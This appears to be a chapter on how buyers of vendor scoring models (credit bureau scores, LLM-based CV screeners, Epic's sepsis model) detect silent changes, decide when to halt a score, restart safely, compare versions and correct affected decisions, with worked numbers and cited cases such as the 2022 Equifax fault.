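When the table gives no clear answer, the buyer can re-score the previous month's real inputs, which are usually far more numerous and varied than its fixed cases. Suppose an employer uses a language model to rate CVs. The model scores 2,000 CVs in May, with an average of 64.0. From 1 June the average falls to 61.0 and stays there for the next 2,000 CVs, although the version field has not changed.

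In early July, the employer resends the stored May requests unchanged. It then prepares the original May CV files with its current software and scores those too.

| CVs scored | Average score | Change from the row above | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May's CVs, scored in May | 64.0 | | |
| May's stored requests, sent again | 61.8 | −2.2 | The vendor |
| May's original files, prepared with current software | 61.3 | −0.5 | The employer's pipeline |
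| June's CVs, scored in June | 61.0 | −0.3 | Different applicants, or chance |

The first comparison is very precise because each CV is its own control. If repeated scores of one CV have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average change over 2,000 CVs has a standard error of about 0.09 points ($3\sqrt{2/2000}$). A fall of 2.2 points is far too large to be chance, and the pipeline's half-point effect is also clearly real.

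The last comparison is much less certain because it involves different people. If candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between the two months has a standard error of about 0.38, so the remaining 0.3 points could easily be chance. The employer has no good evidence that its applicants changed. It should ask the vendor about the 2.2 points and fix its own software to recover the rest.

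Re-scoring 200 randomly chosen CVs would have been enough to find the vendor's change, because the standard error would have been about 0.3 points, still far below 2.2. Finding a fault that affected only a few CVs would take a larger sample, and the employer should look at individual changes as well as the average.

The size of each part can depend on the order of the steps. If the vendor's change mainly lowers the scores of short CVs, and more of the June CVs were short, some of the fall comes from the two causes combined. The employer could measure this by scoring June's CVs with the old version, if the vendor still offers it. When rescoring old CVs, the employer also has to bypass any cache and keep the date in the stored instructions unchanged, because a model that calculates years of experience up to today may correctly give an old CV a different score.

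All of these checks require the original inputs. Luis and colleagues had to exclude one of their two sites from the output analysis because the monitoring platform kept raw data for only 30 days and they extracted it too late. A buyer that finds a shift should immediately suspend routine deletion of the relevant inputs, as far as data protection law allows.

A lender that uses a bureau score has to ask the bureau to run this comparison. The bureau needs to score archived copies of the files with both the old and the current code, using the original application dates.

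## Deciding when to halt

Applications keep arriving while a buyer looks for the cause of a shift. If the vendor's score is faulty, the lender in the running example wrongly refuses another ten people each day it investigates without halting the score. But halting a sound score delays applicants unnecessarily. The buyer can also halt the score for only some applicants.

### Five responses

The mildest response is to keep using the score while someone investigates. This suits weak evidence, such as one odd day on one chart, as long as the lender saves the inputs and sets a date for deciding what to do next. Without a date, the investigation may easily continue after the fault has ended.

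The lender can also send cases near the cut-off to a person. In the running example, a loan officer who reviews scores from 635 to 659 sees all ten people whom the fault would wrongly refuse. Fixed cases show roughly how far the scores have moved, and so how wide the review range should be.

If nobody knows the size of the error, the lender can approve everyone who passes and postpone decisions on the rest. This protects applicants whose scores are too low, but the lender may still approve people whose scores are too high. Equifax's fault seems to have produced errors in both directions. An employer can likewise postpone rejections, which does little harm if the vacancy stays open for weeks.

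Switching to a fallback removes the score from every decision, but applicants still get answers. Stopping all decisions is a last resort for when the fallback relies on the same suspect data or can't handle the volume.

### When holding pays

A simple calculation helps the lender choose. If it keeps using the score, a case goes wrong only if there is a real fault (probability *p*) and the fault reverses that decision (which it does in a share *f* of cases). Each wrong decision does harm *h*, so the expected harm per case is *p* × *f* × *h*. Holding a case costs *d* in delay, whether or not there is a fault. The lender should therefore hold decisions if

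$$p\times f\times h>d, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{d}{f\,h}$$

In the running example, the fault reverses 10 decisions in 1,000, so *f* is 1%. Suppose a wrong refusal causes $2,000 of harm and a delay costs $4 per case. Holding then costs less than continuing when *p* exceeds 4 / (0.01 × 2,000), or 20%.

If the lender holds fewer cases, holding them is worthwhile at a much lower probability, because the same ten wrong refusals make up a larger share of them.

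| What the lender holds | Cases a day during the fault | Share reversed (*f*) | Holding pays once *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 1% | 20% |
| Refusals only | 310 | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| Scores from 635 to 659 | about 60 | about 17% | 1.2% |

If a loan officer's review costs $15 instead of $4, the threshold in the last row rises to 4.5%, which is still low. A lender that thinks there is a 10% chance of a fault should pause its refusals but keep approving applicants.

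Estimating *p* is the hard part, since an alarm at the 1% level does not mean that a fault is 99% likely. Suppose a fault is present on one day in 200, and a check catches it 80% of the time but also raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy days. In 10,000 days, the check raises 40 alarms on the 50 days with a fault and about 100 on the days without one. The chance of a fault after an alarm is therefore 29%, which is high enough to justify holding everything. But if the lender runs 20 such checks and the fault affects only one of them, at least one check will raise an alarm on 18% of healthy days. The chance of a real fault on a day with an alarm then falls to about 2%, which justifies reviewing cases near the cut-off at $4 each but little more. The probability rises quickly if two checks that measure different things, such as fixed cases and reason codes, both raise an alarm.

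### What the rule leaves out

The answer depends heavily on whose harm the lender counts. In the earlier contract example, correcting a three-week fault cost the lender $168,000, or $800 for each wrong refusal. If the lender set *h* at $800 and ignored the applicants' own losses, it would keep using the score until a fault was 50% likely. The harm also varies between applicants. One may get the same loan from another bank the next day, while another may lose a job because she can't buy a car.

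The rule also assumes that the fallback makes no mistakes. Let *g* be the share of cases that the fallback gets wrong and a healthy score would have got right. Holding then pays only if

$$p\,f\,h>d+g\,h$$

If *g* is 0.5%, the threshold for holding everything rises from 20% to 70%. If *g* reaches 0.8%, a complete halt is never worthwhile, because tired loan officers would cause as much harm as the fault.

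An average over all applicants can hide a severe effect on a few. If all ten wrong refusals are among the 50 applicants a day with short credit histories, *f* is 20% in that group, and holding its cases is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 1%. The lender could halt the score for that group alone. However, people with short histories are often young or new to the country, so a long delay for them could itself become unequal treatment.

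The law also limits how far a buyer can weigh one person's harm against another's convenience. A lender can't excuse marking down women's applications by saying that everyone else got a faster answer. In the EU, the duty to suspend under Article 26 will depend on the danger to people, not on what the buyer loses by halting. A buyer can therefore use the rule to decide when to halt earlier than the law requires, but not to justify halting later.

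### Events that should halt a score automatically

Some events are clear enough, or dangerous enough, that the lender's software should act before anyone has looked at them.

The trading firm Knight Capital had no such control on 1 August 2012. According to the US securities regulator (SEC, 2013), Knight had deployed new code incorrectly, which triggered a defective old function in its order system. The system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, another of its systems had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. Such a control could have stopped the excess orders without anyone having to read an email.

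Lending decisions usually do harm more slowly, so a person often has time to decide whether to halt. But a vendor's system could start returning zero for every applicant at 6 p.m. on a Friday. If applications arrive evenly around the clock, the lender would wrongly refuse more than 1,800 people by 9 a.m. on Monday. An automatic halt makes sense for three kinds of event.

The lender should halt the score when the version is unknown, because it has no test results for that version and can't estimate *p* or *f*. The software should compare each version identifier with a list of approved ones. If a single response lacks an identifier, the lender can hold that case alone, but if identifiers disappear from all responses, it should halt the score. Small weekly updates from a vendor would cause frequent halts, which is a good reason to insist on advance notice.

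The lender should also halt the score if results on a deterministic test set change without explanation. If resending the stored request gives the new result again, the lender knows that something at the vendor has changed, so *p* is close to 1. Holding all decisions is then worthwhile if the change reverses more than 0.2% of them. If one of 100 random cases has changed, the true share of affected applicants could be between almost none and about 5%, so the lender can't rule out reversals above 0.2%.

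The software doesn't need statistical tests to detect impossible values, such as a score above the top of the published scale, an account older than the applicant, or the same score for 200 applicants in a row. It should reject each such result and halt use of the score if several arrive within an hour.

A shift in live scores needs a person's judgment, because an advertising campaign aimed at students can produce the same pattern as a fault. Complaints from loan officers and a vendor's notice that it has begun to investigate also need judgment. The response to an alarm from a language model's fixed cases can be partly automatic. Because random variation can cause such an alarm, the software could send cases near the cut-off to a person at once and leave any more drastic step to the manager on duty.

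### A budget for false alarms

A lender that runs 20 checks a day at a 1% error rate should expect 20 × 0.01 × 365 = 73 false alarms a year, falling on about 66 different days because some will coincide. If the lender halted all decisions on each of those days, at $4 per delayed case, the delays would cost $264,000 a year. A three-week fault does $420,000 of harm at $2,000 per wrong refusal, so the halts would be worth their cost only if they prevented such a fault about every 19 months.

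The lender can require stronger evidence, but it will then take longer to notice a real fault. The table compares a fault that moves a daily count by 3 standard deviations with one that moves it by 0.7. In the running example, the daily count for the recent-inquiries reason code moves by roughly 3 standard deviations, and daily approvals move by 0.7.

| Rule for each check | False alarms a year from 20 checks | Average time to detect a 3-deviation shift | Average time to detect a 0.7-deviation shift |
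|---|---|---|---|
| 1% level | 73 | 1.3 days | 19 days |
| 0.1% level | 7 | 2.2 days | 4 months |
| 0.01% level | 0.7 | 4.2 days | over 2 years |
| 1% level, two days in a row | 0.7 | 3.1 days | 13 months |

For the large shift, tightening the alarm level from 1% to 0.1% removes nine tenths of the false alarms and delays detection by less than a day, which adds about eight wrong refusals. Requiring a second alarm on the next day works better than a 0.01% level, because it produces equally few false alarms and detects the shift a day sooner. For the small shift, any of the stricter rules makes a daily check almost useless, and the lender needs a chart that adds up evidence over time.

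Running a confirming check on the same day adds expense rather than delay. At $2 a case, re-scoring 100 fixed cases after every false alarm would cost the lender $14,600 a year. If any score differed from before, the lender would know within the hour that the scoring had changed. If none did, the lender should be less suspicious but continue investigating.

A lender can sensibly start from the number of false alarms its staff can investigate properly. If they can handle six a year, each of the 20 daily checks gets a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%. The lender doesn't have to divide the false alarms equally, and could allow more on refusals in a vulnerable group and fewer on a reason code that rarely affects a decision.

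### The Michigan pause

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from a sepsis model it had bought from Epic Systems. The model is part of Epic's electronic medical records software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Piatek explains in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the model scores each patient from 0 to 100 for the risk of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan alerted staff at a score of 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6.

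The hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were far too many. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee for clinical AI, told Piatek that the volume "felt untenable". The nurses noticed the problem in the course of their work, and the published accounts mention no statistical alarm.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao, Singh and colleagues, 2021) later tested whether the nurses' impression was right. The researchers collected scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, between November 2019 and April 2020. They applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

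| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | more than doubled |

Two weeks later, alerts had reached 1,504 a day, so the rise was real and widespread and not just the result of exhausted nurses losing patience, although smaller hospitals varied widely.

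Two papers explain the alerts differently. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) calls them "spurious" and blames dataset shift, a mismatch between the patients a model learned from and those it now scores. It argues that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, because fevers now often came from a virus. Wong and colleagues accept that this is possible but offer another explanation. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of them may have warranted an alert. The question is unresolved, but the two explanations don't come from opposing groups, since Singh was an author of both papers.

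Cancelled operations alone can't explain the rise in alerts. If the cancellations had removed 3,525 healthy patients who had never triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, raising the share from 9% to 14%, not the actual 21%. Cancellations also can't add alerts, and there were 410 more a day. The additional alerts must have come from newly admitted patients who were sicker, from the model scoring COVID-19 patients incorrectly, or from both. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalized in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so a large part of the rise could have been justified.

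Settling the question would require knowing how many of the patients with alerts had sepsis, before and after. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate accuracy. Deterioration is plausible, given evidence from other models. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* reports that models predicting death after surgery became significantly less accurate when their developers tested them on pandemic data, although those models predicted a different outcome from different inputs.

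The pause could have been right whether the model was scoring patients incorrectly or was correct but producing too many alerts. Many hospitals had built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong response to COVID-19. Nurses also had little time to respond. The cause matters more for choosing the fix, because a hospital should retrain a model that scores patients incorrectly, but add staff or raise the threshold if the scores are correct and the alerts are too frequent.

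### What is lost when a safety alert is off

An applicant has to wait while the lender holds a refusal, but a patient with sepsis may go untreated if a hospital silences an alert. The harm from silencing the alert depends on how much it was helping patients.

The sepsis model may have done little good at Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospitalizations there between December 2018 and October 2019. The model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, yet it would have raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and staff would have had to check about 38 patients to find each of them. In normal times, a week's pause would have put at most about four such patients at risk, even if staff had otherwise acted on every alert.

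Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. The company argued that the low threshold suited a rapid response team, and that nurses and attending physicians should get alerts only at a higher one. It also pointed out that the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. Both points are fair, but at a higher threshold the model would have missed more than 67% of patients with sepsis.

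Later tests of the original model were also discouraging. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers two county emergency departments in 2023, where the median warning time was zero minutes. A score can appear accurate because it picks up signs that doctors are already worried. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before any tests or treatment.

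The best evidence that silencing alerts can leave patients worse off comes from a randomized trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that in late 2019 the hospital showed alerts for 285 emergency patients and silenced them for 313 others. Patients with alerts got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of the hospital over the following four weeks, compared with 22.5. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, note that MetroHealth's system also notified a pharmacist automatically, and conclude that the benefit of such tools seems to depend as much on who receives the alerts and what they do with them as on the model's accuracy.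 This may explain how a weak model could still help in Cleveland, and why the result may not apply to overloaded wards in Michigan.

Other studies have mixed results. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies of various alert systems and finds a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them. In *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, 1.21% of patients died after one health system made Epic's score visible, compared with an expected 1.82%. That is a surprisingly large effect for an alert, and because the expected figure comes from a statistical model, other changes at the hospitals could account for some of it. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarizes a trial that introduced a septic-shock alert in random order and found almost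 no difference in early treatment (39.0% and 38.9%).

On this evidence, a hospital with too many alerts should try milder measures before silencing them entirely. It could keep computing the score in the background and send alerts only to a rapid response team, or raise the score threshold for alerting ward nurses. It could also suppress repeat alerts for the same patient for eight hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, estimated that this suppression would substantially reduce alerts from Epic's newer version, though it wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate. But these measures take time to set up, and Michigan was in the first weeks of a pandemic.

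### The case against automatic halts

A sudden automatic halt at a hospital would remove whatever protection the alert gave, possibly at night and without anyone knowing. Some signals that might trigger a halt are also misleading.

Measured accuracy is the worst trigger for an automatic halt when a score prompts people to act. Suppose a model flags 200 patients, of whom 80 would deteriorate without help. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 40 from deteriorating. The records then show only 40 correct alerts, so the model seems to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the measured share of correct alerts was off by about 65%, although the model had not changed. A hospital that automatically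 halted the model when measured accuracy fell below a set level would be most likely to halt it when it was working best.

An automatic rule can also make the opposite error and leave a harmful model running. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, those patients may die, which makes the prediction look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients in this way and still score well on accuracy, so the rule would not trigger a halt.

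Randomly withholding some alerts would give a clean measurement, but it would leave some patients without a warning that their doctors have come to expect. Ansari and colleagues instead propose a statistical correction, which recovered the true accuracy in their simulations but requires a reliable estimate of how well the treatment works.

A genuine change may be too small to justify a halt. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, warn that statistically significant changes in performance can trigger updates that make no clinical difference. Similarly, a vendor's harmless repair could change one test score by a point and, under an overly sensitive rule, stop a bank's lending for a day.

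These objections are strong against automatic halts based on outcomes or live scores, but weaker against halts for an unknown version or an impossible value, which don't depend on what staff do with the score. The remaining risk is overreaction, which the buyer can limit by making the automatic response as mild as is safe. The lender's software could hold refusals and page someone to decide within two hours whether to widen or lift the halt. A hospital's software could keep alerts running with a warning that they may be unreliable.

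### Who may halt

An alarm is of little use unless a specific person is responsible for responding to it and has the authority to act. Knight Capital's staff received 97 emails, but the firm had no written procedure for responding to a serious technical incident, which the SEC cited among its violations.

Michigan had a committee with that authority. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that such a committee combine clinical and technical expertise, make it easy for staff to report concerns, and tell them what happened to their reports. A committee is well suited to settling rules and reviewing difficult cases, but it may be too slow for the first response. Davis and colleagues note that relying on users to notice problems burdens busy staff and exposes patients to risk until someone speaks up.

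The lender could reserve more disruptive measures for more senior staff. The analyst on duty can send cases near the cut-off to review, the duty manager can hold refusals, and the head of credit risk can switch everything to the fallback. If a senior person can't be reached within an hour, their authority passes down. In the running example, a needless complete halt costs $4,000 a day, while leaving a real fault in place does $20,000 of harm, so the lender shouldn't punish anyone for a reasonable halt that turns out to be a false alarm. Someone whose bonus depends on the number of loans shouldn't be able to overrule a halt alone. Whoever halts the score should record the time, the evidence and the cases covered.

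### A tested fallback and a running clock

Most lenders couldn't switch from a score to manual review overnight. At 15 minutes per application, reviewing all 1,000 daily applications takes 250 hours, or about 31 loan officers working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing only the 310 refusals takes about ten officers, and reviewing only the 60 cases near the cut-off takes about two.

Reverting to an earlier version of the score requires no extra staff, but that version may have the same fault. Equifax's error was in the code that computed attributes, so an older scoring formula on the same server would have received the same wrong inputs. A second bureau's score avoids this problem, but it is usable only if the lender has already worked out a cut-off for it.

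A lender can find out whether its fallback works only by using it. Once a quarter, it could decide 50 random applications with both the score and the fallback, compare the results and time the work. It should also practice the switch itself, since the halted score might still reach the decision software through a forgotten setting. Regular practice also keeps staff able to decide without the score. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of Epic's model silently for their 2026 comparison, but couldn't because the hospitals had come to depend on the alerts for patient care.

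Legal deadlines keep running during a halt, including the 30 days an American lender has to notify an applicant. Suppose the lender holds 310 refusals a day but has only enough officers to review 100, in order of arrival. Someone who applies on day 5 gets an answer around day 16. Someone who applies late on day 15 has about 3,100 people ahead of her and gets an answer on day 46 or 47, after the 30-day deadline. The Equifax fault lasted about three weeks, long enough for this to happen. A lender in this position has two weeks to find more reviewers, obtain corrected scores, or narrow the halt to the 60 or so cases a day near the cut-off, which its officers can finish daily.

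## Restarting, admitting a new version and correcting past decisions

If a lender had halted Equifax's score in 2022 and resumed using it after the partial repair on 6 April, it would have received wrong scores for another two days. When a vendor says it has fixed a fault, the buyer should start testing the score and keep using the fallback to decide cases.

### Lifting a halt

Before restarting, the buyer should know the cause of the fault, or at least which scores it could have changed and by how much. The buyer's fixed cases should return the expected scores, and the scores for a sample of live cases should look normal while those scores are kept out of decisions. A named person should then approve the restart.

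The most useful fixed cases are the ones the fault changed, because they show whether the repair worked. The lender also needs random cases, because a hurried repair can break something else. If 100 random cases all return their original scores, a fault could still affect up to about 3% of applicants (at 95% confidence). If 500 do, the limit falls to 0.6%.

The rule for halting also works for restarting. Suppose the lender in the running example thinks there is a 30% chance that the vendor's repair did nothing. In that case, 100 random cases would all come back clean only about 5% of the time. After a clean run, the chance that the fault is still there is

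$$\frac{0.30\times0.048}{0.30\times0.048+0.70}\approx2\%$$

At $4 per delayed case, holding all refusals is worth the cost only above 6.2%, while holding just the cases near the cut-off is worth it above 1.2%. The lender can therefore resume using the score to refuse people, but should keep holding cases that score from 635 to 659 until it has finished testing live cases.

For the live test, the vendor scores real applicants as usual and the lender stores the results without acting on them. The lender collects 3,000 applications in three days, which is too few to detect a one-point fall in approvals but enough to check the reason codes. If the fault were still there, "recent inquiries" would appear as a reason about 189 times instead of 135, a difference of nearly five standard deviations.

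The person who approves the restart should record the evidence, the version identifier and any group that stays on the fallback. The lender needs new scores for the applicants it kept waiting, since the stored ones may be wrong. It should ask the bureau to supply them without recording a second credit inquiry, which could lower the score.

### When the vendor won't explain the fault

Buyers of hosted language models should expect this, because no provider confirmed any of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected in their four-month survey.

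A buyer can often find out which cases a fault affects by re-scoring stored inputs. Suppose an employer re-scores 2,000 old CVs and finds that scores changed only for those with a gap in employment. It can start using the score again for everyone else and have a person read the CVs with gaps. With only 2,000 CVs, it could still miss a different error that affects one CV in 1,000. A lender that buys a bureau score can't re-score old files itself, so it has to rely on frozen files or a second bureau.

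If the scores return to their old values without explanation, they could easily change again. The lender could restart but re-score all 100 fixed cases every day instead of 20, which costs an extra $14,400 over 90 days at $2 a score. If the scores stay at their new level, the buyer has in effect received a new version and should test it as one. If the vendor neither explains the change nor allows tests, the buyer has no good basis for restarting and should look for another vendor.

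### Comparing two versions before a planned move

When a vendor announces a new version, the buyer should score the same cases with both the old version and the new one. Suppose the lender does this for its last 10,000 applications and applies its cut-off of 660 to each version's scores.

| | New version approves | New version refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version approves | 6,650 | 350 | 7,000 |
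| Old version refuses | 550 | 2,450 | 3,000 |
| Total | 7,200 | 2,800 | 10,000 |

The approval rate rises by only two percentage points, but 900 decisions reverse. The lender can restore the old rate by raising its cut-off, say to 666. If this removes 100 approvals from each row, the new version approves 7,000 people again, but 900 decisions still reverse, 450 in each direction.

The lender should then make the same table for each group it monitors. Suppose the 10,000 include 500 people with short credit histories, of whom the old version approved 250. With the new cut-off, 60 of them lose their approval and 20 others gain one, so the group's approval rate falls from 50% to 42% while the overall rate stays at 70%. McNemar's test shows whether such an imbalance could be chance. With *b* reversals in one direction and *c* in the other,

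$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{60-20}{\sqrt{80}}\approx4.5$$

Values above 2 are rare if gains and losses are equally likely, so the new version almost certainly treats this group less favourably. The lender would need to find out why before using it.

The table can't show which version is right. The lender already has repayment records for many people whom the old version approved and the new one refuses. If these people defaulted much more often than other borrowers, the new version's refusals probably reflect a real risk. The lender has no such records for people the old version refused, so it might at first approve only some of those the new version would accept.

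A lender could set the new cut-off to keep either the approval rate or the expected default rate the same. These two cut-offs can differ, because a more accurate score lets the lender approve more people at the same expected default rate.

The reasons given for refusals need a separate check, even when both versions refuse the same person. If code 14 meant "too many recent inquiries" in the old version and means "short credit history" in the new one, a lender that keeps its old letter templates will send false reasons. Someone should compare a sample of letters with the factors that the new version scored.

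The lender should switch to the new version on a date when staff are available, and keep the old version, cut-off and letter templates ready to use until the new version has run normally for several weeks. It should decide in advance what would make it switch back. If the vendor is about to retire the old version, the lender will not be able to switch back and needs a tested fallback instead.

### Why rescaling can't repair a changed ranking

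Some decisions would reverse even if the buyer ran the same version of a language model twice. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, separated this noise from the effect of a new version. They fixed the exact weights of three pairs of open-weight models, each pair an older version and its successor. Every model scored machine learning research proposals twice under the same instructions, with up to 300 proposals in the main pool.

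They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two runs put every pair of proposals in the same order and 0 if the runs agree on as many pairs as they reverse. They also measured how much of the top 30% changed, since a user might select that group. The last column gives the change beyond the average change between repeated runs of the same version.

| Versions | Tau, old version run twice | Tau, new version run twice | Tau, old against new | Extra change in the top 30% |
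|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 14 points |

In all three pairs, results differed more between the two versions than between repeat runs of either version. The exact amounts are less certain, because elsewhere the paper reports the total change in the top 30% as 37%, 39% and 59%, and for Gemma and Mistral these totals don't match the extra changes in the table. Different handling of ties may explain this, especially for Mistral-Small 3.2, which gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

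That model still wrote specific comments about each proposal, so anyone who read only the comments could have missed the problem. Rewording the instructions restored some of the spread in its scores, and its scores varied normally when it reviewed code. A buyer therefore has to test a new version on its own kind of cases and with its own prompt.

A buyer can convert the new scores back to the old scale if the new version adds five points to everyone's score, but not if it weighs people's qualities differently. For example, conversion would fail if an employer's old screener based 70% of the score on experience and 30% on writing, and the new one reversed these weights.

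| Candidate | Experience | Writing | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 68 | 52 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 56 | 64 |

With a cut-off of 60, the old version selects A and the new one selects B. Lowering the cut-off to 52 lets A back in, but B stays in too. Adding points or stretching the scale can't help either, because any conversion that keeps higher scores higher leaves B ahead of A. Zhang and Yang prove this for a general model of scoring:

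$$s_v(x)=g_v\bigl(w_v\cdot z(x)+b_v\bigr)$$

Here *z*(*x*) lists the qualities of case *x*, $w_v$ holds the weights that version *v* gives them, $b_v$ shifts the weighted sum up or down, and $g_v$ converts the shifted sum into a score. Rescaling can undo changes in *b* and *g*, as long as *g* still gives different cases different scores. But if the relative weights differ and the cases are varied enough, some pairs of cases will change order. For Qwen and Gemma, the best linear rescaling removed less than 8% of the variation in score changes across proposals.

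Rescaling can still reduce the number of changed decisions. When Zhang and Yang compared pinned versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on 220 proposals with a fixed cut-off, 33% of the decisions differed. After rescaling, 19% did, and some of those differences were probably noise. On the 48 proposals they had set aside for testing the version change, only 12.5% of decisions differed, so a buyer relying on a similarly small set could badly underestimate how many decisions would change.

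A changed ranking may also be an improvement. Gemma 4's scores for the proposals had a correlation of 0.59 with human reviewers' ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five open-weight models. An employer whose new version agreed this much better with human reviewers would have little reason to restore the old ranking. The employer should still score all candidates for the same vacancy with one version, even if that means rescoring people who applied before the change.

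Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 requests for deciding whether to reject a new version, rescore everything or just adjust the scale. They set its thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the test gave sensible diagnoses on two later pairs of models. Nobody has yet shown that the same thresholds suit CVs or loan applications.

### Finding the decisions to correct

After a fault, the lender has to find the decisions that the fault affected. It should search from the last date when its fixed cases returned their expected scores, because the fault may have begun well before the first alarm. If the vendor gives a later start date, the lender can check it by having some scores from before that date recalculated. Searching too far back does little harm, because an unaffected score will be the same when recalculated.

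The lender then selects records from its log according to when the vendor computed each score, which also catches scores the lender reused weeks later. The lender should include approvals and withdrawn applications, because someone offered too high a rate may have turned down the loan.

For each record, the vendor must run the correct code on the person's file as it stood on the original date. Today's file would give a misleading answer. If the lender wrongly refused a woman in March, she may have taken an expensive loan elsewhere and missed a payment, so her current score could be low partly because of the fault.

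The vendor's list of affected people determines who gets help, so the lender should check a sample of the people the vendor calls unaffected. The Equifax class settlement filed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, for example, covers only people whose transactions appear in Equifax's 2022 analysis, so it excludes anyone that analysis missed.

The lender uses the corrected scores with the cut-off and price list that were in force at the time. In the running example, the three-week fault affected 630 people.

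| Result with the corrected score | People | What the lender should do |
|---|---|---|
| Should have passed | 210 | Reopen the application and apologise |
| Rightly refused | About 190 | Send a corrected letter if a reason was false |
| Rightly approved | About 230 | Lower the rate and refund anyone who paid too much |

Reopening an application takes more than a new offer, because the applicant may have already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. The lender could offer to refinance that loan or pay compensation. An employer can't reopen a job it has filled, but it can invite the people it wrongly rejected to interview for the next one.

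Refunding past overpayments doesn't fully correct a loan that was priced on a wrong score. Suppose a woman borrowed $20,000 for five years at 9% when her correct score would have given her 8%. She pays about $9.64 too much each month. If the lender discovers the error after a year, it has to refund the extra $116, lower the rate, and reduce her balance by about $72, because she owes that much more than she would have at 8%. If nobody corrects the loan, the mistake will cost her about $578 over the five years.

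### People it favoured, and scores it can't recover

Some faults also raise scores, so the lender will have approved people it would normally have refused, or charged some borrowers too little. A signed loan agreement normally doesn't let the lender raise the rate because its vendor made a mistake, and the borrower did nothing wrong. The lender should honour the loan, try to recover any loss from the vendor, and mark the record so that it doesn't distort later tests of the score. If the lender has approved the loan but not signed an agreement, it can reconsider, but it should first check whether the applicant has relied on the approval, for example by paying a deposit.

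In a hospital, some at-risk patients may have received no alert because their scores were too low. Staff should contact these patients before making any administrative corrections.

Sometimes nobody can recover the correct score because the vendor has deleted the inputs or retired the model. The lender should then give applicants the benefit of the doubt. If it knows the fault never lowered a score by more than 25 points, it can have a loan officer review everyone who scored between 635 and 659. That is about 1,260 people over three weeks, including all 210 whom it wrongly refused, and at $15 a review it costs $18,900. If the lender doesn't know how large the errors were, it could invite everyone it refused during the fault to apply again.

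A language model may score the same CV differently each time, so there may never have been a single correct score. If the pinned version still works, the employer can use it to score the CV 20 times and take the average. Otherwise, a person should reread the CV.

### What followed the Equifax fault

When Equifax notified lenders and insurers in the summer of 2022, it offered to reimburse them if they gave affected customers the interest rates or premiums that correct scores would have produced. The Pennsylvania Attorney General reports that dozens of lenders and insurers did so, but does not give the number of customers or the total paid. In March 2024, the office was still urging lenders to review their loans from March and April 2022. Equifax agreed to keep accepting requests until the end of 2024.

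The offer depended on lenders doing the work. If a lender ignored it, its customers kept paying the higher rate. The published descriptions also mention only rates and premiums, so the offer seems to have done nothing for people whom lenders refused altogether.

| Date | Action | Amount | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| From summer 2022 | Equifax's offer to lenders and insurers | Not published | Their customers |
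| March 2024 | Pennsylvania settlement | $485,000 | The state |
| January 2025 | New York settlement | $725,000 | The state, and some consumers |
| January 2025 | Federal penalty | $15 million | A federal penalty fund |
| August 2026 | Class settlement, preliminary approval | $100 million | Claimants, lawyers and administrators |

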